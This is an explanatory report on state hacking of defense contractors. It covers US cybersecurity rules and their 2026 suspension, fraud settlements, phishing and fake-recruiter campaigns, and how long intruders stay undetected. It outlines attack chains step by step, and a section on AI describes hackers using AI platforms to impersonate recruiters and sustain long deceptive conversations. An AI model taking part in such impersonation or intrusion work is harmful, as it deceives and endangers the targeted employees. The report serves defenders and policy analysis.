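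The government sets the level of protection for each contract according to the sensitivity of the data that contract needs. A company that makes parts for ten weapons could therefore build up a revealing collection of data even though none of its contracts required extra protection.

### From contract clause to certificate

The US rules work in four steps:

1. **The contract.** A clause called DFARS 252.204-7012, from the Defense Department's purchasing rules, obliges contractors and subcontractors to safeguard sensitive defense information and report cyber incidents. If they store the data with a cloud company, that company has to meet a federal security standard too.
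2. **The controls.** The company has to meet 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They cover matters such as who may use a system, how the company monitors it and how it responds to an incident. The company also has to write a security plan that describes its systems, and a second plan for fixing any gaps.
3. **The score.** The company assesses itself. It starts with 110 points, subtracts some for each unmet requirement and files the result in a government database.
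4. **The certificate.** The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a program for checking whether companies really do what the first three steps require.

GAO dates the 110 requirements to 2016, while CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* says contractors have had to implement them since 2017. The department created CMMC in 2020 and simplified it after companies complained about cost and complexity. The current design has three levels:

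| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information that is less sensitive than CUI | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the CUI is defense related, otherwise the company |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110 plus 24 more | A Defense Department assessment center, every three years |

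The department planned to introduce these checks in four phases. Phase 1, which relied mainly on self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025. Phase 2 was to begin a year later and require outside certification for many Level 2 contracts. Level 3 would have followed in 2027 and the full program in 2028, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*.

Phase 2 did not begin, because the department suspended it on July 13, 2026. A September 3 memo instructed contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from contracts. The suspension was still in force at the House hearing on November 18. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, assess themselves and report incidents.

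Officials declined to rule out canceling the program, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems, which sells compliance services, says in its summary *CMMC Pause* that these include clearer marking of CUI and possibly a narrower restart of Phase 2. The department had not approved any of the steps at that point.

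### What the audits found

The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the required protections. The auditors checked ten companies, too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole industry, but the department responded to the finding by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

GAO's March 2026 audit examined the government's plans for CMMC, not the companies' networks. The plans met six of the seven standards GAO uses for a complete strategy. They partly met the seventh, because the department had not systematically assessed outside factors that could derail the program, such as a shortage of assessors. By December 2025 the program had authorized 92 assessment firms and certified 633 individual assessors. If even one in ten of the 200,000 companies needed an outside assessment every three years, each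 of the 92 firms would have to complete about 72 assessments a year.

The department could waive the certification requirement if it ran short of assessors. GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the program.

The audit also found that the government's training and free help had reached few people. The program's managers wanted about 113,000 purchasing staff to take an introductory course within a year of the program's start, but only 267 had completed it by September 2025. The National Security Agency offers contractors free threat intelligence and helps them find weak points in their networks. About 1,600 participants used its services, equivalent to less than 1 percent of the 200,000 companies.

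### Lawsuits over false security claims

Prosecutors can also use the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits false claims for payment. An insider can bring the case and keep a share of the proceeds. The most detailed recent example is a $13 million settlement with two aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, on November 3, 2026. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes the allegations, which cover work for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA from 2018 to 2024.

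Outside consultants told the companies in November 2018, and again in September 2024, that their systems lacked dozens of the 110 controls. The government calculated that they would have scored −59 the first time and 21 the second. A score of −59 is 169 points below the maximum of 110, so some of the 110 controls must count for more than one point. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* says a company now needs 88 points to file even a conditional Level 2 self-assessment.

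The government alleged several other failures:

- For long periods, the companies had no security plan describing their systems.
- At times, they had no proper plan for fixing known gaps.
- For 20 months they kept engineering and manufacturing documents with a cloud provider without making sure that it met the federal standard.
- ILC Astrospace filed no current score from late 2020 on, and ILC Dover's did not follow the rules.

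The companies did not admit liability, and the government did not allege that anyone had broken into their networks. If the allegations are true, the companies knew about serious gaps for almost six years and kept billing the government. The government also alleged that missing or faulty scores made the companies ineligible for some contracts during that period.

The case began with a lawsuit by ILC's former director of cybersecurity, who will receive $2.35 million. In a smaller settlement in June 2026, an Alabama contractor agreed to pay $507,144 over cybersecurity violations, according to a Justice Department release cited by RSI Security, another compliance vendor. With outside certification suspended, such lawsuits are one of the few ways to catch a company that overstates its security. They usually come years late, and the ILC case depended on an insider who was willing to sue.

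### Weak enforcement, small budgets or the wrong controls?

The best-known early thefts happened before the rules existed. Titan Rain, the RSA breach and the thefts that Su Bin admitted all happened before 2016. The Defense Department had worked with selected companies to protect sensitive information since 2007, but the 110 requirements came later.

The rules were in force during both the 2018 theft from the undersea warfare contractor and the intrusion that CISA investigated at an unnamed defense company in 2021. Neither company's compliance record seems to be public, so it is hard to say whether they broke the rules or followed them and lost the data anyway.

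Weak enforcement is the explanation with the most evidence. Several years ago, the inspector general found protections missing, and the ILC allegations describe the same problem continuing until 2024. Bayer and colleagues found that the Navy did not enforce its own stricter terms. Companies have also been slow to report intrusions, so officials had less chance to learn which protections were failing.

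Part of the problem is that small firms have limited means, and a company with five employees is unlikely to have a security team. But Boeing lost the C-17 files despite requiring two-factor authentication for remote access, and Lockheed Martin, which spent millions of dollars on its defenses, said it almost missed the intruder in 2011. More money for small suppliers would not have prevented the Boeing intrusion. It might have prevented the one at Lockheed Martin if it had protected the partner whose login details the intruder used.

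The third explanation is that the controls were never meant to stop a determined state. NIST wrote a separate set of 35 enhanced requirements, SP 800-172, for advanced persistent threats. CMMC uses 24 of them, and only at Level 3, so most contractors never had to adopt the protections designed for the hackers described here. During the suspension, officials may not require Level 3 assessments at all.

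The 2021 intrusion shows why both basic and advanced protections matter. The intruders logged in with a former employee's account. The basic safeguards that apply to even the least sensitive contract information include limiting access to authorized users, so someone had probably neglected the simple task of closing the account. But the intruders had several other ways in, so closing it would not have kept them out.

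Better enforcement would probably stop many simple intrusions and make skilled hackers work harder. How many state thefts it would prevent is much less clear, because there seems to be no public comparison of break-ins at companies that do and do not meet the 110 requirements. The Pentagon does not seem to know which controls matter most either. In July 2026 it asked contractors which ones meaningfully reduce risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

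### The argument over cost

Companies object most to the cost. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told the House subcommittee that preparing for a Level 2 assessment, paying the assessor and making the fixes needed to pass would cost just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee. The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, with about $31,000 going to the assessor and the rest to the company's preparation, paperwork and staff time.

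The Pentagon did not count the cost of new systems and security staff because contractors that handle CUI were already required to have the 110 controls in place. CSIS considers this reasonable but notes that repairing a poor network can be expensive. Leaving out these costs is fair to a company that has told the government for years that it complies, but it is harder on a new supplier, which has to pay for the controls and the assessment at the same time.

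By July 2026 the department had largely taken the industry's side. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, wrote that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry quickly, according to *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026). She also cited the shortage of assessors and said small firms were giving up defense work. In September she added that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment records a company's defenses only on the day it takes place. She wants continuous checks instead, and better protection for factory machinery, which she said CMMC ignored.

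Davies said that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its questions and that over half favored the pause. But the responses give less support to her argument about cost. Hive Systems cites a Federal News Network investigation of internal summaries of 997 responses. Some respondents complained about assessors' fees, but respondents also frequently mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information needs protection. Many of these costs come from the 110 requirements, which the department kept. Suspending the assessments saves a company the assessor's fee and some preparation, but the company still has to buy the software unless it decides not to comply.

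The assessors want mandatory outside checks restored. Matthew Travis, who heads the Cyber AB, the body that accredits assessors, writes in *The Cyber AB's Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance* that there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party assessment. His organization has an interest in the outcome, but the ILC allegations support his concern about self-assessment. Davies's point about one-day checks also applies to self-assessments. A Level 2 company has to repeat its self-assessment only every three years, though it must confirm every year that it still complies.

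Lattie wanted the government to mark CUI more precisely so that fewer companies would have to pay to meet the requirements, but he did not ask for the requirements to be weakened. He said the department's task force had reached the same conclusion. He and another witness also proposed secure online workspaces, where a small supplier could use sensitive files without building its own system to store them. Giddens thought these workspaces could reduce how much data companies keep after bidding for a contract, but machinists would still need some drawings on paper.

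## How do state hackers reach defense engineers through personal email and social media?

State hackers write to defense engineers through LinkedIn, Facebook and private email, posing as recruiters, friends or Google's security staff. They try to get a password or persuade the engineer to open an infected file. Researchers have documented such approaches by North Korean, Russian and Iranian groups, along with break-ins at several European defense companies. They have not publicly identified any weapons files that the hackers took.

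A contractor can filter email, log activity and cut off suspicious connections on its own systems, but not on an employee's Gmail account or home computer. The 110 security requirements for contractors apply to company systems, so a company can meet all of them even if its engineers use weak passwords for their personal email.

Private email accounts sometimes contain snippets of classified information because their owners were careless or in a hurry, according to *Russian Hackers Hunt Hi-Tech Secrets, Exploiting U.S. Weakness*, a February 2018 Associated Press investigation carried by CBS News. Embarrassing personal details can also help a spy service blackmail or recruit someone. A hacker who controls the account can write to the owner's colleagues in the owner's name, or try the same password on the company's network. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Targeted manipulation* (2024)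 concludes that Iranian hackers use private accounts both to collect information and to get into well-defended networks.

LinkedIn users publish their employers, job titles and skills, so hackers can find targets there without being sent a list of executives, as Su Bin's hacker was. An engineer who gets a job offer on the site has good reason not to mention it at work, so security staff may not hear of it until after a break-in.

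### A false job offer, step by step

Operation Dream Job is the researchers' name for a series of campaigns in which Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, sends fake job offers, mostly to people in aerospace and defense. ESET (2020), a Slovak security firm, reconstructed a similar operation with help from two European victims. The attacks took place between September and December 2019, against aerospace and military companies in Europe and the Middle East:

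1. The attackers set up LinkedIn profiles of invented personnel managers at Collins Aerospace and General Dynamics, two large American contractors.
2. They found employees of the companies they wanted to enter and sent them attractive job offers through LinkedIn's messaging service.
3. Once an employee showed interest, they sent a password-protected archive, either through LinkedIn or by email with a link to Microsoft's OneDrive. Security software usually cannot scan a file that is locked with a password.
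4. The archive contained a shortcut. When the employee opened it, a PDF with salaries for the supposed jobs appeared in the browser. In the background, the shortcut copied a Windows tool, renamed it and scheduled it to run the attackers' instructions at regular intervals.
5. Those instructions typically downloaded one malicious program, which then loaded a second that could carry out the attackers' orders.
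6. The attackers sent the data they had gathered to Dropbox, using a modified version of a free program.

The employee got the salary details the recruiter had promised, so nothing seemed wrong. The attackers also named folders after companies such as Intel and Nvidia, and signed some of the malware with a certificate in the name of a real software company in Pennsylvania.

The attackers compromised at least two defense and aerospace firms in Central Europe, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. ESET could not find out which files the attackers were after, but the job titles of the people they approached suggested an interest in technical and business information.

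At one company, the attackers also tried to steal money. They found an unpaid invoice in the victim's email and asked the customer to pay it into an account the attackers controlled. The customer questioned the amount and, when the attackers pressed for payment, wrote to the victim's real address, which alerted the victim. Risking access to a defense company for a single payment was reckless for a spy operation. In 2020 ESET found only hints that Lazarus was responsible, but it later attributed the operation to the group with high confidence.

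In 2022 someone posing as a Meta recruiter sent two coding tests to an employee of a Spanish aerospace company. According to ESET's *Lazarus impersonates Meta on LinkedIn to attack an aerospace company in Spain* (2023), the employee downloaded both and ran them on a company device. The employer could not see the LinkedIn conversation, but the attackers still needed someone to open their files on a machine with access to the company's network.

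Lazarus then installed LightlessCan, a remote-control program that performs the functions of many ordinary Windows commands without running them. Monitoring software often looks for those commands, so the intrusion is harder to detect. The group also encrypted its malware so that it could be decrypted only on the intended victim's machine, which makes it harder for researchers to study.

Lazarus has used other employers' names too. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Lazarus attackers mimic job recruiters* describes a fake Amazon recruiter who approached a defense worker in the Netherlands in 2021 and a fake BAE Systems recruiter who targeted a Turkish defense company in 2022.

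### The attacks on drone makers in 2025

From late March 2025, ESET saw Lazarus attack a metal engineering company in Southeastern Europe, and an aircraft parts manufacturer and a defense company in Central Europe. The attackers probably got in with fake job offers again. In this version, the target receives a job description and a PDF reader to open it with, and the reader contains hidden code. The attackers' main program, ScoringMathTea, gave them full control of an infected computer.

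ESET thinks the hackers were at least partly looking for drone technology. One of the malicious files had the internal name "DroneEXEHijackingLoader.dll", and at least two of the three targeted companies work on drones. One helps produce at least two drone models that Ukraine uses. The Record reports that at least one of the malicious emails mentioned drones.

This is good evidence of why Lazarus chose these companies but weaker evidence of what it wanted from them, and ESET calls its view a hypothesis. The companies also make other military equipment, some of which European countries have sent to Ukraine. North Korean soldiers were fighting for Russia at the time, so their government had reason to want information on that equipment too. ESET does not report that Lazarus stole any drone designs.

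Lazarus had used ScoringMathTea for nearly three years by then. This reuse helped ESET attribute the attacks, but the attacks still worked. ESET believes this is partly because employees in sensitive industries still know too little about the risks of a suspicious hiring process.

### Russian attempts on private Gmail accounts

The Associated Press found that Fancy Bear, a group that US intelligence agencies say works for the Kremlin, had targeted at least 87 people who worked on drones, missiles, stealth fighters and other sensitive technology. Its reporters identified them from about 19,000 lines of the hackers' phishing data, which the security firm Secureworks had collected. The data is incomplete and covers only March 2015 to May 2016, so the real number is probably higher.

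Most of the messages went to private Gmail accounts. James Poss, a retired Air Force general who ran a drone research partnership, received what looked like a Google security alert as he was leaving for the 2015 Paris Air Show. He clicked on it, realized his mistake and stopped before entering his password.

As many as 40 percent of the 87 targets, or about 35 people, clicked on a link. It is unknown how many then entered a password, and Poss's case shows that this number could be quite different from the number who clicked. The investigation did not establish what the hackers stole, if anything.

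Fifteen of Fancy Bear's targets worked on drones, making them the largest group of weapons specialists on its list. Another target was a senior Boeing engineer on the X-37B, a secretive unmanned space plane. The hackers went after his account less than two weeks after Russia's deputy prime minister cited the X-37B as a sign that Russia's space program was falling behind. The timing may be a coincidence, but the hackers had evidently found out which projects their targets worked on.

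The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian hacker groups targeted email accounts around the world* reports that the private correspondence of former Secretary of State Colin Powell, General Philip Breedlove and Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, appeared online after Fancy Bear had targeted them. Powell said he had lost two years of email. The public learned of those thefts because someone published the messages, but a government that stole an engineer's email for its own weapons program would have every reason to keep the theft secret.

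### Iran's invented friends

Some Iranian hackers spend much longer gaining a target's trust. Proofpoint's *I Knew You Were Trouble* (2021) describes "Marcella Flores", supposedly an aerobics instructor in Liverpool. Her Facebook profile had a photograph by May 2018, and by late 2019 she was in contact with an employee of a small subsidiary of an aerospace contractor. For at least eight months she sent the employee friendly emails, photographs and a video. She was also Facebook friends with several other people who said they worked for defense contractors.

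In early June 2021 "Marcella" sent the employee a survey about diet, which fitted their earlier conversations. The survey was a spreadsheet with instructions to enable its hidden content. Doing so would have installed a program that recorded details of the computer and its network, and searched files for lines containing "user", "pass" or "vpn". Employees often use a VPN, an encrypted connection, to reach a company network from home, so any login details the program found might have let the hackers log in as the employee. The program would then have emailed its findings to the hackers and deleted its records.

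Proofpoint, which sells email security, blocked the message. It attributes the persona to a group loosely aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, based partly on an investigation by Facebook, which had removed a network of similar profiles that July.

The target was a supply chain manager, whose work would normally involve contact with other companies. Proofpoint suggests the group may attack small subsidiaries to reach larger contractors on the same network.

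Hackers can also get useful information without any malware. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes a fake recruiter who, in the summer of 2020, obtained the résumé of an employee at an American contractor cleared for classified work. A résumé can reveal who works on a program and what skills the program needs. That year, Iranian hackers posed as a psychologist, offered to hear from military personnel with post-traumatic stress, and tried to get their work contact details. The agency draws partly on classified reporting and does not name the victims, so outsiders cannot check these cases.

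Fake recruiters were active again in 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran. Gulf News' *Fake jobs, hidden malware* relays findings that Unit 42, a research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, gave to CNN. Iranian hackers approached software engineers in aviation with fake job postings and infected video-conferencing software, and in one case impersonated a US airline. Unit 42 did not believe the hackers had breached any of the aviation companies. The engineers worked closer to civil aviation than to weapons, but the same lure would suit a defense engineer.

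### How hackers use AI

In February 2026, Google's threat researchers described four main threats to the defense industry, according to The Hacker News (2026). One, which Google associated with North Korea and Iran, was hackers approaching employees directly and exploiting the hiring process. The others were attacks on companies whose technology is used in Ukraine, risks from breaches at manufacturers, and Chinese break-ins through edge devices, which connect a company's network to the internet. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* warns of fake recruitment portals and attacks on personal email, which employers cannot see.

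Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that hackers increasingly used AI in the last quarter of 2025 to research targets, manipulate people and develop malware, and that AI made them more productive. Unit 42 thought AI had generated the fake airline advertisement of 2026.

Google published newer findings that November. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers were, between them, using AI platforms to impersonate recruiters, analyze stolen information and spread through networks. The next day, *Pakistani hackers are spying on defense workers with fake job sites* (Starks, 2026) covered research by the security firm Lookout on realistic recruitment websites that infected visitors with spyware. Most of the targets were job seekers in India.

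AI may change long deceptions like that of "Marcella Flores" more than fake job advertisements, which people could already write convincingly with ease. The Flores deception took someone months of work. An AI model could keep up many such conversations at once, making it practical for a spy service to target junior engineers this way. Google's findings support the idea that AI saves hackers time. There is less evidence that it makes their approaches more convincing, and Lazarus was already fooling aerospace employees in 2019.

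### How far each campaign got

An approach does not always deceive anyone, and a deceived employee does not always lose data:

| Campaign | People approached | People deceived | Data shown to be stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake US contractors, 2019 | Employees of aerospace and military companies | Some, at two or more companies | Hackers copied data, but its contents are unknown |
| Fake Meta recruiter, 2022 | Several employees of a Spanish company | At least one | None identified |
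| Drone-related attacks, 2025 | Employees of three European companies | Probably some | None identified |
| Fancy Bear, 2015–2016 | At least 87 | Up to 40 percent clicked; unknown how many gave a password | None identified from the 87 |
| "Marcella Flores", 2018–2021 | One employee in detail, with several others as online friends | At least one corresponded for months | None; Proofpoint blocked the malware |
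| Fake aviation recruiters, 2026 | Software engineers | Unknown | None known from aviation companies |

The last column probably understates the losses. Two victims cooperated with ESET in the 2019 case, but it still could not tell which files the attackers wanted. Private mailboxes are even harder to investigate, because a contractor cannot examine their login records without the owner's help.

### Which defenses helped?

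Proofpoint's filter stopped the diet survey before it did any harm, but only because the message passed through an email system that Proofpoint protected. If "Marcella" had sent the survey to an unprotected private account, the outcome would have depended on what the employee did.

Two-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, but it does not stop an employee from running an infected coding test, so companies also need to control which programs can run on their computers. A list of approved programs may not be enough, because in 2025 Lazarus used legitimate Windows programs to load its malicious files. A system that checked only the main program would have let those files load.

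Some firms keep their most sensitive data off networked computers. Keven Gambold, a drone consultant whom Fancy Bear had targeted, told the Associated Press that his company processed clients' confidential data on stand-alone computers and sent hard drives by courier. This protects the files even if an employee opens a malicious email, but sending drives by courier would be slow for a project with hundreds of suppliers.

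The easiest way for the government to help would have been to warn people. Of the 31 targets whom the Associated Press interviewed, only one had heard from US officials. He was a security consultant who had once worked for the Air Force's investigative service, and he thought someone there had recognized his name. People familiar with the matter said the FBI had known the details of the phishing campaign for more than a year. A senior FBI official replied that the number of attempted hacks had overwhelmed the bureau. That is a fair explanation for delays, but sending 87 emails to engineers on sensitive programs would have taken little work once officials had identified them.

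Employers have little power over private accounts, and many US states forbid them to demand the passwords. The Defense Security Service, which then oversaw the protection of classified technology at contractors, told the Associated Press that it had no "insight into or oversight of anyone's personal email accounts". A company can still ban private email on work computers, forbid staff to send work files to their own accounts, and offer them training and security keys to use at home.

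A company can also ask employees to report suspicious approaches. In fiscal year 2022, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency received more than 26,000 reports of suspicious contacts from cleared contractors, according to Air University, although only some involved social media. Job offers are the hardest to catch this way, because employees who report them may have to admit to looking for other work. A company might hear about more of these offers if staff could report them to someone other than their manager.

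## How long do intruders stay, and who discovers them?

State hackers often spend months in a company's network before anyone notices them. In the espionage cases that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time to discovery was 122 days. Chinese hackers targeted the defense contractor QinetiQ North America for almost three years. Companies find some intruders themselves, but at QinetiQ the Navy, NASA and the FBI each had to alert the company to a problem.

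### How investigators measure dwell time

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's first entry and discovery. Investigators search the victim's logs and files for the earliest trace of the intruder, then count the days from that trace to discovery. Security firms usually publish the median, the middle value when stays are ordered by length.

According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the global median time that intruders spent in a network before being detected fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 days in 2025. Spies may still stay longer than two weeks.

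Mandiant's median dwell time covers only intrusions that someone discovered and Mandiant then investigated. A spy who has been inside a network undetected since 2021 does not affect it. If the victim finds him in 2027, his long stay could raise that year's median, so a rising median can mean that defenders are getting better at finding intruders.

The figure also mixes spies with criminals, including gangs that lock a company's files and have to announce themselves to collect a ransom. In 2025 the median stay in ransomware cases was nine days, and in 44 percent of those cases the victim learned of the break-in from the attacker.

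Suppose an investigator handles five espionage cases, each discovered after 122 days, and four ransomware cases, each discovered after nine days. The median is the fifth of the nine values, 122 days. If the investigator takes on two more nine-day ransomware cases, the median becomes the sixth of 11 values, nine days, even though the espionage was discovered no sooner.

Ransomware explains only part of the low median stay in Mandiant's data. It accounted for 13 percent of the 2025 investigations, and about 59 percent of the other intrusions were also discovered within a month. Other quick crimes, such as stealing customer records and demanding money for them, probably lower the median as much. Of the hacking groups Mandiant encountered that year, 41 percent were after money and 16 percent were spies.

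Missing logs can make an intruder's stay look shorter than it was. *M-Trends 2026*, Google's summary of the same findings (Kutscher, 2026), describes keeping logs for 90 days as standard practice. If an intruder arrived a year ago, investigators may find no trace older than three months or be unable to date the entry at all. The measured stay also ends at discovery, even if the company then needs months to get the intruder out.

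### APT1 and the long stays of 2025

In 2013 Mandiant reported that Unit 61398 of the Chinese military, which it called APT1, had stolen blueprints, test results and business plans from at least 141 organizations. Across all the intrusions Mandiant investigated, the median time intruders spent in a network before being discovered was 243 days in 2012 and 229 days in 2013.

The median stay for espionage intrusions in 2025 was about half the 2012 median for all intrusions. Defenders have therefore probably become faster at finding spies, though the comparison is loose because the 2012 figure is not broken down by motive. Stays of more than a year also became rarer, falling from 19 percent of Mandiant's cases in 2018 to 6 percent in 2025.

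Some spies still stay in networks about as long as the typical intruder did in 2011. Kutscher reports stays of nearly 400 days for hackers using BRICKSTORM, a remote-control program they hide on network devices. Mandiant links one group of these hackers to China.

The method exploits the fact that many of the devices connecting a company's network to the outside cannot run the security software used on employees' computers and ordinary servers. These devices also store little data, so investigators find few traces. The hackers install BRICKSTORM on such a device, probably capture passwords there, and use them to log in to the servers that run the company's virtual machines. The program can survive a restart and standard clean-up.

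If an intruder goes undetected for 400 days, a company that keeps logs for 90 days has lost the records of the first 310, including the break-in. Defense contractors have reason to worry about this, because Chinese hackers often reach them through devices where intruders can stay that long.

### QinetiQ North America, 2007–2010

QinetiQ North America, the American arm of a British company, made drones and military robots. In *China Cyberspies Outwit U.S. Stealing Military Secrets*, Riley and Elgin (2013) reconstructed the intrusions at the company for Bloomberg News from emails and reports that the hacking group Anonymous stole from HBGary, a security firm working for QinetiQ, and leaked in 2011. Former HBGary executives confirmed that the documents were genuine. The documents are unusually frank because nobody meant them to be public. However, many of the harshest judgments come from consultants,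 and QinetiQ declined to comment.

In December 2007 an agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service told QinetiQ that two employees in Virginia were losing confidential data from their laptops. The Navy had come across the data during another investigation. The agent did not say who the hackers were or that they were attacking other defense contractors, because that information was classified. It took QinetiQ two more years to find out who its attackers were.

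QinetiQ hired a forensics expert, Brian Dykstra, and gave him four days. He said he had neither the time nor the data to check whether the hackers had reached other employees. He warned in his report that the company was "likely not seeing the full extent" of the intrusion.

On January 7, 2008, NASA warned QinetiQ that hackers had tried to break into the agency from one of the company's computers. QinetiQ treated this and the attacks of the following months as separate incidents. That year, a security team found that someone in a parking lot in Massachusetts could reach the corporate network over an unsecured Wi-Fi connection. The team also found that Russian hackers had been stealing data through a secretary's computer for more than two and a half years.

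In 2009 the Chinese hackers spent 251 days copying source code and engineering data from at least 151 machines in the division that worked on drones and robots. They took 20 gigabytes in small packets, averaging about 80 megabytes a day, which would be easy to miss in normal company traffic.

The hackers next appeared in March 2010, when they logged in remotely with a network administrator's stolen password. The password was enough because QinetiQ did not use two-factor authentication. Mandiant had found the problem months earlier and recommended a fairly cheap fix, but QinetiQ ignored the advice, according to a person familiar with Mandiant's report. In four days the hackers searched at least 14 servers. They also reached a computer holding an inventory of the company's sensitive weapons technology and source code.

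QinetiQ then hired two firms, HBGary and Terremark. HBGary installed scanning software on more than 1,900 computers, but it failed to load on at least a third of them and missed some known spyware on others. The firms also quarreled. Terremark said the hackers seemed to know HBGary was looking for them and were using its technology to delete the evidence.

By mid-June the investigators thought the network was clean. In early September the FBI called to say that QinetiQ was losing data again. The investigators returned and found malicious software, some of which had been there since 2009. Employees who thought the scanner slowed their computers had started deleting it, with approval from the company's technology staff.

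Cost was one reason for the delays. William Ribich, who ran the drone and robotics division until November 2009, said he had to weigh an uncertain risk against growing bills for security products and consultants. "You finally have to reach a point where you say 'let's move on,'" he told Riley and Elgin. His view would have been harder to defend if the company had known that the same hackers were attacking the whole industry. The Pentagon gave about 30 defense companies secret briefings about the attacks in 2007 and 2008, but it is unclear whether QinetiQ was one of them.

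Terremark concluded in late 2010 that the group Mandiant later called APT1 had targeted QinetiQ since 2007 and had been inside its network continuously since at least 2009, so QinetiQ may have removed the first intruders for a time. Dwell time is usually counted until an intrusion is detected, which for the first known intrusion was the Navy's call in December 2007. A statistic based on that date would leave out almost everything the hackers did at QinetiQ.

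### The unnamed defense company, 2021–2022

The intruders described in CISA's October 2022 advisory had access to a defense company's network for about a year, starting in mid-January 2021. CISA began its response in November 2021, so they went undetected for at most about ten months. It is unclear how they got in or who first noticed them.

The longer the intruders stayed, the more the company lost. If it had found them after 14 days, it would have stopped them before they collected contract files from shared drives in February. If it had found them after 122 days, in mid-May, it would have been too late to protect those files but still before the large theft that began in late July. Even a very fast response might not have protected the mailboxes, which the intruders searched within four hours.

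The advisory gives no single reason for the delay, but much of what the intruders did looked like normal work. They used real accounts, ordinary software and a common cloud service. They also deleted files they had left behind and shut down a program that was probably a security tool.

CISA recommends several checks for intruders who log in with real passwords. A company can look for an account that connects from two places too far apart for anyone to have traveled between them in time, or for several accounts used from the same internet address. It can also watch for activity on normally unused accounts. That last check might have exposed these intruders, who used a former employee's account.

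More than one state group was probably in the network, which makes it harder to measure how long intruders went undetected. Each group had its own date of entry, and finding one did not necessarily reveal the others, just as QinetiQ's Russian and Chinese intruders were discovered separately.

Other companies also had to wait for a public warning. Industrial Cyber's *Hackers used Impacket, Exfiltration tool to steal data from DIB organization* pointed out that the agencies published the advisory almost nine months after the intruders lost access and did not explain the delay. The agencies may have shared the warning signs privately before then. Companies that relied on public advice could not search their logs for those signs until October 2022. By then, any company that deleted logs after 90 days had none left from the period of the intrusion.

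### Who notices first

In 2011, companies discovered only 6 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, and outsiders reported the rest. By 2025, companies found 52 percent themselves, outsiders such as police and security firms reported 34 percent, and the attackers announced the other 14 percent.

Intruders tend to stay longer when outsiders discover them. In 2025, the median time to discovery was nine days when the company found the intruder and 25 days when an outsider did. In 2015, the medians were 56 and 320 days. This doesn't necessarily mean outsiders are slower at detection, because they often report cases the company has already missed and may notice only after stolen data has turned up elsewhere.

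| Who notices | What reveals the intruder | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Unusual logins or requests for data | Lockheed Martin in 2011 | Needs good logs and staff to check them |
| A government agency | Stolen data found in another investigation | The Navy's call to QinetiQ in 2007 | Data has already left, and secrecy may limit the warning |
| A partner or customer | An attack that comes from the company's computers | NASA's warning to QinetiQ in 2008 | Sees only the attacks on its own network |
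| A security firm | Traces of hacking tools | HBGary and Terremark in 2010 | Usually needs the company to hire it and give it access |

An outsider who finds stolen data may also have no easy way to warn its owner, as Shawn Carpenter learned while tracing the Titan Rain hackers.

None of these routes is enough alone. QinetiQ received warnings from the government and a customer and hired several security firms, but it responded too narrowly to the early warnings and did not fix a known flaw. A company with a strong security team can also miss an intruder, as Lockheed Martin almost did.

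### What a survey of 11 contractors found

US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment, depends heavily on private companies. Airlines provide more than 90 percent of the military's capacity to move passengers. These contractors don't design military equipment, but an intruder in their networks could learn about a deployment or try to disrupt it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* (2014) found about 50 intrusions and other incidents that occurred between June 2012 and May 2013. At least 20 were successful intrusions by advanced persistent threats, all of which officials attributed to China, but Transportation Command knew of only two of them.

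The committee also asked 11 contractors which intrusions they had detected in roughly the first half of 2013:

| Contractors | Intrusions reported |
|---|---|
| First information technology company | 24 |
| Second information technology company | 4 |
| One airline | 4, including one from August |
| Five other airlines and three shipping companies | 0 |

One company reported 75 percent of the 32 intrusions. It may have been an especially attractive target, but it may also have been better at finding intruders. Companies can report only the intrusions they detect, and the committee cautioned that the eight contractors that reported none could have had intruders without knowing it.

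FBI records support that caution. Between June 2012 and May 2013, the bureau notified 16 of the command's contractors of intrusions or other incidents. Six were airlines and two were shipping companies, together half the list. In the committee's survey, these industries accounted for only four of the 32 intrusions. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different companies and periods, and the FBI's list includes incidents that may not have succeeded. But it suggests that hackers were interested in airlines and shippers well beyond the one airline that reported intrusions.

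Counts of reported incidents therefore partly measure how well companies look for intruders, and so does the Pentagon inspector general's later count of incidents at contractors.

### Why the command did not hear

From 2010, the command's contracts included a clause requiring companies to report certain intrusions. The clause covered more than 80 companies, but by August 2013 they had sent only two reports. The two companies that sent them told the committee that they had not been obliged to do so.

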